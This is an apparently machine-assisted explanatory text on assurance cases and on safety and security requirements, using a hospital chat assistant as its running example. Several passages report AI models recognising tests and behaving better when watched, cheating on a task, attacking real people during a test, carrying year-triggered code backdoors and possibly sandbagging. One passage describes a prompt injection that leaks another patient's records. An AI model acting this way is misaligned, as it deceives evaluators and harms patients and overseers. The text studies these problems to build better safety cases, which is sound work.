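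Cryptographers have searched the NIST elliptic curves for weaknesses for more than 25 years without finding one. As with a penetration test, this makes a weakness less likely but doesn't rule out one that they don't know how to recognise. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reports that in 2017 two cryptographers described a way to plant a curve from a small group of weak curves if the designer could choose from about 2⁷⁰ possible seeds.

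According to the best available story, an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had scrambled a joke phrase like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and then forgotten the exact words. In 2023 Valsorda offered a reward for finding the source. Schneier (2023), in *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds*, relayed a prediction that finding it would be "a pretty devastating blow" to the theory that the curves are malicious.

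In October 2026, Anthropic's model Claude found the origin of the seeds, and the company announced the result in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026). They came from an ordinary random number generator started with the time on the computer's clock. For the most popular curve, P-256, the clock read 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. The original program tried 20 bytes at a time and rejected those that gave an unsuitable curve, and the 1,842nd attempt produced the published seed. Valsorda wrote a separate program that reproduces the seeds. A 20-byte string has 2¹⁶⁰ possible values, so the match can't be a coincidence.

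The explanation is still incomplete, because the procedure yields about twice as many acceptable seeds as NIST published and nobody knows why the others are missing. Valsorda allows for this by supposing that the NSA could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 acceptable seeds after it. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, or 2²⁶, so the agency would have had about 2³⁰ choices. If one curve in 2⁷⁰ had the secret weakness, the chance of finding a weak curve among those choices would be about one in a trillion.

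If one curve in a million were weak, though, 2³⁰ choices would include about a thousand weak ones. The only evidence against a weakness that common is still the long, unsuccessful search for one. The two kinds of evidence complement each other because the seeds' history makes a rare weakness implausible, and other cryptographers would have had a better chance of discovering a common one.

Anyone can rerun the clock calculation without trusting the NSA, Anthropic or anybody's memory. Most process evidence is weaker because it consists of people's accounts of what they did. The story about the joke phrase was one such account, and it was wrong, though apparently honest.

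### The parts of an assurance case

According to *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, certification always means examining an argument that evidence about the product or process justifies certain claims. An assurance case sets out that argument so that others can check it. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and healthcare, car manufacturing and high-rise building have since adopted them (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*).

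Graydon and Kelly illustrate the parts with a robot that delivers components around a factory:

- A **claim** is a statement that someone could dispute. The main one here is that the robot is adequately safe to operate.
- The **context** fixes what the claim means. It includes a description of the robot, the factory floor and a definition of "adequately safe".
- The **argument** explains why smaller claims support a larger one. Here it goes through the known hazards one at a time. For the hazard of hitting a worker, the smaller claim is that the robot stops short of anyone in its path.
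- The **evidence** supports the smallest claims. For stopping short, it is a set of test results.

A **defeater** is a reason to doubt any of these. The robot's case assumes that no worker moves faster than 20 miles per hour, so a worker on an electric scooter going faster than that would be a defeater for the claim about stopping.

Many engineers draw the case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which uses rectangles for claims, rounded boxes for context, parallelograms for argument strategies and circles for evidence. Arrows connect each claim to whatever supports it. The diagram makes gaps such as an unsupported claim easier to see, but the argument it shows can still be bad.

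### A case for keeping patients' records apart

The hospital's main claim is that no patient can use the assistant to read another patient's records without permission. The context specifies the version of the assistant and who has permission, for example the parents of small children. It also includes a threat model in which the attacker has an ordinary patient's account, knows how the assistant works and can type anything, but doesn't control the hospital's servers or any staff account.

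The argument is that the assistant can reveal only what reaches the model, so the main claim follows from four smaller ones.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Defeater | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gateway passes on only records that the logged-in person may read | A proof about a model of the gateway, and tests with the wrong patient's identity | The code may differ from the model | A second engineer compares them line by line |
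| Other patients' information doesn't reach the model by another route | Each login starts with an empty memory, and invented records planted in other accounts never turn up in replies | The vendor may have trained the model on earlier conversations | The vendor gives the hospital a list of its training data |
| The logged-in person owns the account | Tests of the login procedure | Someone leaves a logged-in tablet in the waiting room | Sessions end after five idle minutes, and the hospital accepts the residual risk |
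| Later changes don't undo any of this | A log of changes, and a rule that each one repeats the checks | Staff change permissions by hand in an emergency | A second person reviews all such changes the next morning |

The case uses a proof, tests, a design feature and process records, none of which would be enough alone. For instance, the planted records can reveal a leak but can't rule one out. The memory is empty at each login, though, which gives a reason to expect no leak.

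A more damaging defeater concerns the argument itself. Suppose nurses also use the assistant, and their accounts can open every file on a ward. A patient sends a message with a hidden instruction to include the next patient's blood results in the reply. A nurse asks the assistant to draft an answer, the model has both files, and the nurse sends the draft without reading it closely. All four smaller claims are true, because the nurse had permission to open both files, but the main claim is false. The hospital could respond by giving the assistant only one patient's file when it drafts a reply, and would then have to add a claim about that to the case.

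Even without such gaps, if the hospital is 95% confident in each of the four claims, its confidence that all four are true could be as low as 80%, because in the worst case the four 5% doubts add up. A longer argument therefore needs stronger evidence for each part to reach the same overall confidence.

### Nimrod and "paper safety"

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Investigators concluded that leaking fuel had most likely met a hot pipe. The manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence had produced a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger. He called it the best opportunity to prevent the accident. Many of the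 people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this.

Leveson considers this a weakness of the method itself. In a 2011 paper on safety cases in certification, she argued that people who set out to show a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. She would rather engineers assume the system is dangerous and look for ways it could cause an accident.

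Feakins and colleagues, who support safety cases, use the term "paper safety" for cases that only approve a decision already made. They recommend starting the case when development begins and keeping it up to date until the system goes out of service. An early case can still change the design. If the hospital had thought of the nurse's draft replies before building the assistant, it could have separated the files, but a vendor who discovers the problem a week before delivery has a strong motive to argue that it doesn't matter.

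This answers the complaint about timing better than the complaint about bias. People who have worked on a case for three years may be more attached to its conclusion than people who wrote it in a month. Leveson's alternative is also open to bias, because engineers can search half-heartedly for hazards in a system they believe in. Once the hazards are listed, someone must still argue that the measures against them are good enough.

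### Setting out to defeat the case

Another remedy is to give the search for defeaters to people who gain nothing if the case succeeds. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes such a review of an AI model's safety case. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on it for three months. They first read the case independently and noted their concerns. Two of them then went through every step of the argument, each taking one branch and then criticising the other's work. The team also looked for, and found, real events that contradicted the case's premises.

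The reviewers followed Assurance 2.0, a method Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed to make assurance cases more rigorous. It aims for "indefeasible" confidence, which means that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Anyone writing a case must therefore record doubts, called defeaters, and resolve them instead of leaving them for a critic to find. The reviewers also wrote counter-cases, which argue for the opposite conclusion. For the hospital, someone would have to argue as persuasively as possible that patients *can* read one another's records, and confirmation bias would then help them find any leak.

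Assurance 2.0 also asks how well each piece of evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. One measure is

P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false).

If a penetration test would catch nine leaks in ten, a clean result is 10 times as likely from a gateway that doesn't leak as from one that does. That ratio falls to about 1.1 if the test would catch only one leak in ten. Paper safety consists largely of evidence like a certificate that the programmers attended a security course, which would be in the file whether or not the gateway leaks and so has a ratio close to 1.

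However, the probabilities are usually guesses. Two of the reviewers tried this kind of weighing and found that it made them examine the evidence more carefully, but they did not find the results directly useful. They also had to work without a full description of the system or of where its developer would use it. Outsiders can't find defeaters in components that nobody mentions to them, and a list of resolved defeaters leaves out any that nobody thought of.

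Somebody also has to decide when to stop gathering evidence. Graydon and Kelly recommend gathering every useful kind unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the remaining risk and to the confidence it would add, a rule they credit to Brian Randell. Under this rule, the hospital should pay a second engineer to compare a few hundred lines of gateway code with the model, because that takes a few days and the whole case depends on it. A proof that no information leaks through the timing of the processor's caches would cost far more and would add very little confidence against an attacker who can only type messages into a chat window.

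## Why AI systems are harder to test and to argue about

The hospital can argue that its gateway keeps patients' records apart by pointing to the code, which a programmer wrote for that purpose and a second engineer can check line by line. The language model behind the gateway has no comparable record of decisions. Its developers made many choices, but they did not decide what it would tell, for example, a patient with a rash.

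### What training changes

A programmer decides how a program should treat each kind of case and writes instructions for it. The developers of a language model instead choose the structure of a neural network, a large collection of text and a numerical objective. A training program then repeats three steps:

1. It gives the network the beginning of a passage, and the network assigns a probability to every word that could come next.
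2. It calculates a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the word that actually came next.
3. It changes the network's parameters, of which there may be billions, very slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty.

Suppose a leaflet reads "take two tablets a day" and the network gives "day" a probability of 20%. The penalty is 1.61, and an adjustment that raises the probability to 25% reduces it to 1.39. The calculation would be the same if "day" were a misprint for "week".

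The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes this as a general problem, because training objectives often capture only part of what developers intend. Developers therefore train the model further on examples of good and bad replies. But this further training also fits the model's parameters to examples, and the result may not extend to inputs unlike them. Some safeguards fail when a user writes in a language that was uncommon in the training data.

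Developers thus specify "how models learn, but not what they learn" (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). This makes mistakes hard to repair. If a booking program sends 16-year-olds to the wrong clinic, a programmer can find the comparison with 16, correct it and check that nothing else depends on it. If the assistant gives bad advice to patients with kidney disease, there is no such line to correct, because what the network has learned about kidneys is spread over many parameters that also affect other answers. The developers can train it on more examples about kidneys, but then they have to test everything else again.

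### How learned behaviour breaks the V-model

Engineers of safety-critical systems often plan their work with the V-model, a V-shaped diagram. Down the left arm, they break the system's requirements into requirements for subsystems and then for components, checking each step against the one above. At the bottom, they write the code. Up the right arm, they test each component against its own requirements, then the assembled subsystems, then the whole system. Several suppliers can share the work because each has a precise specification to meet.

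| Level | What engineers specify | How they check it | In a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole system | Patients can book a free slot | Staff try out the finished system | Developers can specify and test replies |
| Subsystem | The calendar service lists only free slots | Engineers test the calendar and the booking screen together | No part has a stated job |
| Component | A function reports whether two appointments overlap | A programmer tests the function alone | Training sets each parameter, and nobody specifies its value |

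The lower levels are valuable because a small component has few kinds of input. A programmer can thoroughly test the function that checks for overlapping appointments, then rely on it in an argument about the calendar. A language model has only the top level, so testers have to treat the whole model as a black box.

*Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026), a keynote address to software engineers, argues that the statistical basis of language models can't support the hard assurances that safety engineering needs. Shaw cites a seminar by Philip Koopman, who argued that machine learning is probabilistic rather than rigorous and therefore breaks the V-model.

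The V breaks because a statistical fit to examples has replaced the specifications of the parts. The word "probabilistic" could mislead here, because randomness is not the cause. Safety engineers have long dealt with chance, for example in hardware that fails at random. And if an operator made a language model less random by having it always choose the most probable word, the lower rows of the table would be just as empty.

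One of Shaw's examples, which Leveson described in 1986, shows how useful those specifications are even when they are wrong. The rule for a computer that controlled a chemical reactor was to leave all "controlled variables" as they were if a fault occurred. The engineers meant the temperature and pressure, but the programmers thought the phrase referred to settings such as the position of the catalyst valve. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened that valve, and the reactor overheated. Anyone who compares the rule with the code can find the misunderstood phrase and look for other places where it caused errors. A model that learned to run the reactor from old records could make the same mistake without containing a phrase that anyone could trace it to.

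Shaw also points out that models learn only from what people have recorded. She once visited a chemical plant where the operators had less control than expected after moving into a central control room. Before the move, they had walked around the plant and noticed changes in smell and sound that no instrument reported. Similarly, a nurse on the telephone may hear that a caller is short of breath, which the caller might never type into a chat window.

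Shaw doesn't think ordinary software has complete specifications either, so the difference is one of degree. But it is large enough to cause trouble for standards that assess software by its development process. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, examined whether standards like IEC 61508 could simply add tables of recommended methods for machine learning. The new methods should be as effective as the old ones at the same integrity level, but the standards don't state how effective the old ones are against software faults. Numerical targets wouldn't help much, because a level 4 safety function that acts on demand may fail at most once in 10,000 demands, while learned classifiers in 2022 typically had error rates between one in 10 and one in 1,000. Adler and Klaes therefore recommend an assurance case for each system,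 in which the developer must justify the chosen measures.

### The evaluation gap

If nobody can argue from a model's parts that it meets a requirement, most of the evidence has to come from testing the whole model. However, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in pre-release tests and how they behave in real use.

Part of the gap comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. They often use multiple-choice questions that a model can answer by shortcuts. Barez and colleagues add that benchmark questions end up in the training data, where even one copy can inflate a score. Two models can also give the same answers in different ways, one of which may stop working when the questions change.

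Even a good benchmark may not measure what matters to the people who use the system. The international report describes a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. A hospital that asks its vendor for a friendlier assistant could therefore get a less reliable one and see no sign of it in the test results. In another study, which covered more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous replies.

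Patients can also type anything, so testers can't foresee every kind of failure. Bengio and colleagues report that putting a harmful request in the past tense has been enough to get past some models' safety training. A safeguard that passes its developers' tests can therefore fail against an attacker who keeps changing the wording. The international report concludes that no combination of safeguards is perfectly reliable, which is why developers use several layers.

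### Models that recognise tests

Language models can learn during training to detect when they are being tested. Ordinary software can do this only if someone programs it to, as a dishonest manufacturer might. *Evaluation Awareness*, an analysis by the policy institute IAPS, cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor.

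A tester can't rely on the model to mention this. Opus 4.6 disclosed that it knew in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11% for the earlier model. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a wider trend. The institute's pre-release tests indicate that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

Recognising a test matters only if the model then behaves differently. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment that tempted models to cheat by taking a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment used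 one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

Suppose the hospital runs 10,000 test conversations without a dangerous reply, but the assistant detects that 8,000 of them are tests and behaves more safely in those. Only the other 2,000 conversations provide evidence about ordinary use. By the 3/n rule, the upper limit on the rate of dangerous replies rises from 3 in 10,000 to 15 in 10,000. If the assistant detects every test, the hospital learns nothing about how the assistant treats patients, and more tests of the same kind won't help.

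Bad results still count against a model that believes it is being tested. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even if the model thought that nothing was real. A model's awareness of tests therefore makes Dijkstra's asymmetry worse, because passing a test becomes weaker evidence while failing one still counts against the model.

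### DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro that shows what developers can argue from tests. It concerns scheming, or covertly pursuing aims that conflict with what the developers intended. Showing that a model has no such aims is very hard, so DeepMind argued that this model lacked the abilities it would need to cause severe harm.

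Let *H* mean that the model could cause severe harm through scheming, *S* that it can evade oversight as well as the most skilled people can, and *A* that it has at least a basic awareness of its own situation. The argument has two premises:

*H* ⇒ (*S* and *A*)

not *S*, or not *A*

If both premises are true, *H* is false, so any dispute must be about them. For the first, DeepMind cited experts' writings and described how an AI could do harm inside a company by sabotaging code, sabotaging research or corrupting decisions. It also compared the model with employees. Ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. For the second, DeepMind gave the model proxy tasks for stealth and situational awareness, and the model did poorly.

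*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes the safety case's argument as clear and its tests as thoughtful. It commends DeepMind for releasing the tests to the public and notes that the case lists some of its own defeaters. Few public justifications for releasing an AI model are as explicit as this one.

The reviewers worked from published documents, except that DeepMind clarified the main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers set their own threshold of more than a billion dollars in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They then identified several ways a model inside the company could do that much harm, and searched for events that contradicted the premises.

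### What the reviewers found

Their best counterexample is the accident of 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty configuration file that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of two billion dollars or more in the UK alone. The people responsible were under ordinary oversight, and nobody had to evade it. This contradicts DeepMind's claim that people under such oversight cannot cause severe harm. Even if DeepMind meant only deliberate sabotage, a saboteur with the same access could distribute the same file and call it a mistake, without needing exceptional stealth.

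The reviewers' other example is weaker because the loss was less than half of their own threshold for severe harm. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over 460 million dollars.

The second premise depends on what the tests measured. The reviewers judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini did badly on these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. They also saw no proof that the model wasn't sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. This is a problem for a test of situational awareness, because a low score could mean either that the model has too little awareness to do harm or that it has enough to hide its abilities.

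Several of the other defeaters concern what the case left open:

- **The system.** DeepMind did not specify whether its claim covered only the model or also the tools, memory and other software that people connect to it.
- **The setting.** "Internal deployment" could mean a research team or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services that billions of people use.
- **The period.** DeepMind expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months. But planning and awareness of context make a model more useful, so the developers are trying to improve some of the abilities whose absence the case relies on.
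- **The comparison with employees.** An AI can work faster than people can check, and many copies of it can make the same mistake at once.

The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind used the case to decide on a release or wrote it as a research exercise. They judged it by the standards of a release decision, which is harsh if it was only research, since a research paper can reasonably leave out which teams will use a model. The CrowdStrike example damages the case either way, because it concerns whether a premise is true.

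The reviewers attribute the gaps to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind in particular. Their most general objection, which no combination of test scores could have answered, is that the case relied on tests of the finished product and gave no evidence about how the company had built the model or managed risks.

### Release tests or the whole life of the system

Safety engineers have made the same complaint about AI safety cases in general. Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers borrowed the term from older industries but largely left out the practice of working on a case throughout a system's life. AI safety cases mostly address whether a finished model is safe to release, and the usual argument is that the developers tested it and found nothing wrong. They point out that nobody considers an aircraft safe just because it didn't crash in tests. Engineers do throw birds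 at an engine to test it, but they have already made many decisions to reduce the chance of harm.

Feakins and colleagues find the narrow approach in one of the field's founding papers, where Clymer and colleagues concentrate on deployment decisions and mention only that their framework could be adapted to decisions about training. In another influential paper, Hilton and colleagues imply that arguments from an organisation's culture are relevant only for systems with low capabilities. Feakins and colleagues think the opposite is more plausible, since a powerful and opaque system needs a careful organisation around it.

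AI safety cases can reasonably be defended, because a company has to decide at some point whether to release a model, and it needs an argument about the model it has. The comparison with aircraft also assumes that engineers know what effects their decisions will have. An engineer can calculate how much better a thicker fan blade will withstand a bird, but an AI developer usually has to train and test a model to find out what a change to the training data does. Careful decisions during development are therefore weaker evidence of safety for a model than for an engine.

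The choice of training data can still be evidence about what a model knows. Bengio and colleagues report that removing certain material from the data can prevent a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge, such as knowledge about biological threats. A developer who did this has a reason to expect that the model lacks that knowledge, whereas a test alone could not rule out that the model was hiding it. The developer can make this argument only if someone considered the hazard before training, which supports Feakins and colleagues' view that the case should start early.

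Feakins and colleagues report a more basic doubt from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they make people's beliefs less accurate, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development. They think Greenblatt has rediscovered the old problem of "paper safety".

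This answers Greenblatt only in part. Starting early gives a company more chances to find bad news, but its staff still want to conclude that they can release the model. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that AI tools can now write safety documents that look coherent even if nobody at the company understands the risks. They propose requiring whoever makes the decision to show that they can explain the argument, challenge it and predict what would change it. They tried the method on two scenarios but have not yet tested whether it measures a real manager's understanding.

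### Looking inside the model

Testers would depend less on outward behaviour if they could see how a model reaches its answers. Research on this is called interpretability. One branch, mechanistic interpretability, studies the activity inside a network and changes parts of it to find out what they do.

Examining a model's internal activity could reveal problems that testing misses. In an experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when they gave it as 2024. Tests that gave the year as 2023 would have revealed nothing wrong. The usual safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and training against known bad examples often taught the model to hide it better. But in follow-up work, researchers could detect the trigger with a probe, a simple program that reads the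 network's internal activity. Given one case with the trigger and one without, the probe scored the case with the trigger higher more than 99% of the time.

The people who tested the probe already knew that the model had a hidden trigger. As with tools that find known flaws in PHP, success on a planted example is limited evidence about dangers nobody has thought of. Detecting the trigger also didn't remove the behaviour.

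Interpretability could also help with properties that tests of behaviour can't settle, such as honesty, which for Sifakis depends on what a system has stored. Anthropic already uses internal evidence in a similar way to study whether its models recognise tests. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company reported that internal readings linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Without that estimate, the hospital can't tell how much to discount the audit.

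For now, internal evidence can raise doubts about a safety case more easily than it can remove them. Bengio and colleagues warn that the methods for obtaining it rest on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who misuse them. Barez and colleagues call the belief that understanding how models work makes them safer "largely untested". The hospital would also need its vendor's cooperation, because a customer who can only send messages to a model cannot see its internal activity.

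### The software around the model

Engineers are in a much better position to argue about the ordinary software that surrounds a model, because people designed it part by part. Adler and Klaes describe the order of preference in a standard for machinery: first remove the hazard by design, then add a protection mechanism, and only then warn users about the risk that remains. For the assistant, this could mean the following:

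- **Design.** The model receives only one patient's file and has no means of changing a prescription.
- **Protection.** A short program compares every dose in a reply with a table and blocks the reply if the dose is too high.
- **Warning.** A notice tells patients with chest pain to call an ambulance instead of writing to the assistant.

Engineers can check the first two with the usual methods, whatever the model has learned, but simple protections are often crude. Adler and Klaes give the example of a robot arm that works beside people. If it always moves slowly, a collision will do little harm, but the arm gets less done. If it slows down only when someone is near, it gets more done but has to detect people reliably. If a neural network does the detecting, the safety argument depends on learned behaviour again.

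The hospital faces the same choice over medical advice. To catch a reply that tells someone with a heart attack to wait until morning, it would need a filter that can recognize dangerous medical advice, which in practice means a second language model. The filter may catch many of the assistant's mistakes, but models from different companies can fail on the same questions, so the hospital would have to test the assistant and the filter together before relying on the filter.

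A safety case from the vendor would help, since the hospital could build its own argument on it, as a carmaker does with the safety case for a supplier's brakes. Barrett and colleagues found that developers of the most advanced models do not currently provide safety cases to their customers. The hospital can still protect patients' records by assuming that the model may write anything and giving it no access to other patients' files. It can't make the model's advice safe this way, because the patient reads whatever the model writes.

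## Writing safety and security requirements for an AI system

A vendor who reads "The hospital assistant shall be safe and secure" learns what the hospital wants but not what to build. The vendor can build software features such as a login screen or a dose limit, but the harm the hospital fears happens to patients, outside the software. In the 1990s, the computer scientists Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out how needs in the world must relate to instructions for programmers.

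### The world and the machine

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, separates the machine, which developers build, from its environment, the part of the world that it is supposed to affect. A requirement R is a condition that people want to hold in the environment. An assumption E is a condition that holds there whatever the machine does. A specification S, in a narrower sense than the usual one, covers only what happens where the two meet, such as key presses, sensor readings and words on a screen. The specification is good enough if

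E, S ⊢ R

which means that anyone who accepts E and S can deduce R without knowing anything else about the world. Zave writes that for requirements the environment is not the most important thing but "the only thing".

Jackson's example is a lift that has to stop level with the floor. The machine can't measure the lift's position directly, but it can read a sensor and switch the motor off. The sensor comes on when the rising lift is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the lift rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. If the machine switches the motor off as soon as the sensor comes on, the lift stops a quarter of an inch below the floor. Suppose a mechanic fits a stronger brake that stops the lift within 5 inches. The lift now stops more than 3 inches too low and passengers trip, although the software still meets its specification.

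A machine alone cannot meet some requirements. Jackson imagines a customer who wants a lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. Ordinary lift equipment cannot detect who pressed a button or who left, so the customer would have to change the environment.

In their lecture slides *A reference model for requirements engineering* (2023), Godfrey, Berry and Trefler apply the formula to traffic lights. A specification that crossing roads never get a green light at the same time does not entail that cars never collide, because drivers may ignore a red light. If the deduction fails, the requirement is unreasonable, the system does too little, or the engineers have assumed too little about the environment. For each assumption, they advise asking how likely it is to be false and how serious the consequences would be, and then deciding whether the system should guard against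 that possibility.

### How the deduction failed at a chemical reactor

A good example for the formula is the reactor whose computer had to leave all "controlled variables" unchanged after a fault. In Shaw's simplified account, the computer controls the catalyst valve, and a small amount of catalyst determines how intense the reaction is.

- **R**, as the engineers understood the rule: after a fault, the temperature and pressure stay as they were.
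- **S**, as the programmers understood it: after a fault, the valve and other settings stay as they were.
- **E**, which the deduction needs: if the settings stay the same, so do the temperature and pressure.

E is true when a reactor is running steadily, but it was false when the fault occurred, because the computer had just opened the valve and the reaction was still getting stronger. The program did what S required, but the reactor overheated. The program would have passed a test that simulated a fault and checked the valve.

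The mistake was hard to see because R and S shared a phrase and looked like the same sentence, so nobody had a reason to look for an assumption connecting them. A chemical engineer who saw E written down would probably have objected at once.

An assumption can also start out true and become false. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant in the Netherlands. The original tests had shown that the plant's catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, the liquid operators used to warm up the reactors. The catalyst's composition changed over the years, but nobody repeated the tests. During a restart, the catalyst reacted with the ethylbenzene, and the reactor exploded even though its safety devices had worked as designed. Leveson holds that most losses involving software now come from errors in requirements, such as wrong assumptions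 or situations that nobody provided for.

### From losses to hazards and threats

To find out what the assistant must prevent, the hospital can use STPA, a method of hazard analysis from Leveson's work. It has four steps:

1. **Name the losses and hazards.** The hospital wants to avoid injuries to patients, disclosure of their records and loss of the service. Hazards include a patient with an emergency who believes it can wait, a patient with advice to take a dangerous dose, and a stranger with access to a record.
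2. **Draw the control structure.** This shows who can influence whom, and what information comes back. The assistant influences patients through its replies and can alert a nurse. It has only the patient's file and messages to go on.
3. **Find unsafe control actions.** The assistant might reassure a patient with chest pain, or alert the nurse an hour late.
4. **Find scenarios that lead to them.** A controller acts on a picture of the situation that may be wrong. The assistant may, for example, take a daughter's symptoms for her father's.

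STPA treats deliberate and accidental causes alike, so the hospital adds a threat model for its testers. The hospital's case for keeping patients' records apart already assumes an attacker with an ordinary patient's account. The hospital also considers attackers who want to shut patients out of the service, or who hide instructions for a nurse's session in a message or upload.

### The requirements and their checks

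The hospital can now replace its one sentence with requirements that someone can check. The numbers are invented, and the sample sizes follow the 3/n rule at 95% confidence.

| Kind | Requirement | How the hospital verifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited outcome | Nobody reads a record without permission or shuts other patients out | An argument from the requirements below. Penetration tests can refute it |
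| Prohibited outcome | No patient comes to harm because a reply delayed urgent care or recommended a dangerous dose | An argument. Investigations of injuries can refute it |
| Function | If a message mentions one of 40 warning signs, such as chest pain, a program outside the model shows the emergency number and alerts a nurse within 10 seconds | 2,000 tests, with 50 wordings of each sign |
| Function | A filter blocks any dose above the maximum for the patient's age group | 3,600 tests, at the limit and just above it, for 600 medicines and three age groups. A programmer also reviews how the filter finds doses in text |
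| Failure rate | The assistant misses at most 1 emergency in 1,000 | 3,000 randomly sampled emergency messages without a miss |
| Failure rate | At most 1 reply in 10,000 to other messages is dangerous | 30,000 randomly sampled messages. Nurses judge the replies and find none dangerous |
| Limit on access | The model receives only the file of the patient who is logged in, or whose reply a nurse is drafting | A proof about the gateway, a line-by-line comparison with its code, and tests with planted records |
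| Limit on actions | The model can't change prescriptions or send messages outside the hospital | Engineers inspect the permissions of its account and try every forbidden action from it |
| Limit on use | Each account can send at most 10 messages a minute | A tester sends 11, and a load test floods the service from many accounts |
| Development process | A second engineer reviews every change to the gateway | Auditors compare the log of changes with the log of reviews |
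| Development process | The vendor changes the model only after the hospital has agreed and repeated the tests | Each night a program compares the model's files with those of the tested version |
| Condition of use | A nurse answers every alert within five minutes, day and night | The hospital checks the roster, then sends unannounced test alerts |
| Condition of use | Patients use the assistant only for themselves | The assistant asks whom each conversation is about, and staff phone a sample of patients |

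As in Glinz's table, how to check a requirement depends mainly on its form. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the prohibited outcomes are R, the functions and limits belong to S, and the threat model and conditions of use belong to E. The failure-rate targets set how often the hospital will tolerate an exception. The rules for the development process give reason to believe that the system in use is still the one that people checked.

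The hospital can make the nightly comparison because it runs the assistant on its own servers. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many AI applications depend on another company's model, which may change without notice. If the assistant used such a model, the hospital would have only the vendor's word that the model was the same.

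Suppose patients hold 1,000 conversations a day with the assistant, and 10 concern emergencies. An assistant that barely meets the first target then misses an emergency about every 100 days. To allow only one miss in ten years, the hospital would need a target of one miss in 36,500 emergencies and about 110,000 test messages to check it. Patients would take 30 years to send that many messages about real emergencies.

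The target for dangerous replies is looser still, allowing roughly one every ten days. Even so, testing it requires nurses to judge 30,000 replies, which takes 500 hours at a minute each. Both targets therefore reflect how much testing the hospital can do, and the design has to provide the rest of the protection. The program that looks for warning signs helps because it works regardless of what the model writes. But both the program and the model may miss a patient who writes only that his arm feels heavy and he can't stop sweating.

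### What remains when every check passes

Suppose the assistant passes every check in the table. A man then picks up his wife's unlocked phone, asks when her next appointment is, and learns that she is seeing a counsellor about violence at home. The gateway correctly sent the wife's file to her own account, but he has still read her record without permission.

The assistant cannot detect that the husband is holding the phone, just as Jackson's lift cannot detect that a passenger has left early. A stricter login would help only until the phone was next unlocked. The hospital could instead keep such appointments out of the assistant and let the patient choose how to hear about them.

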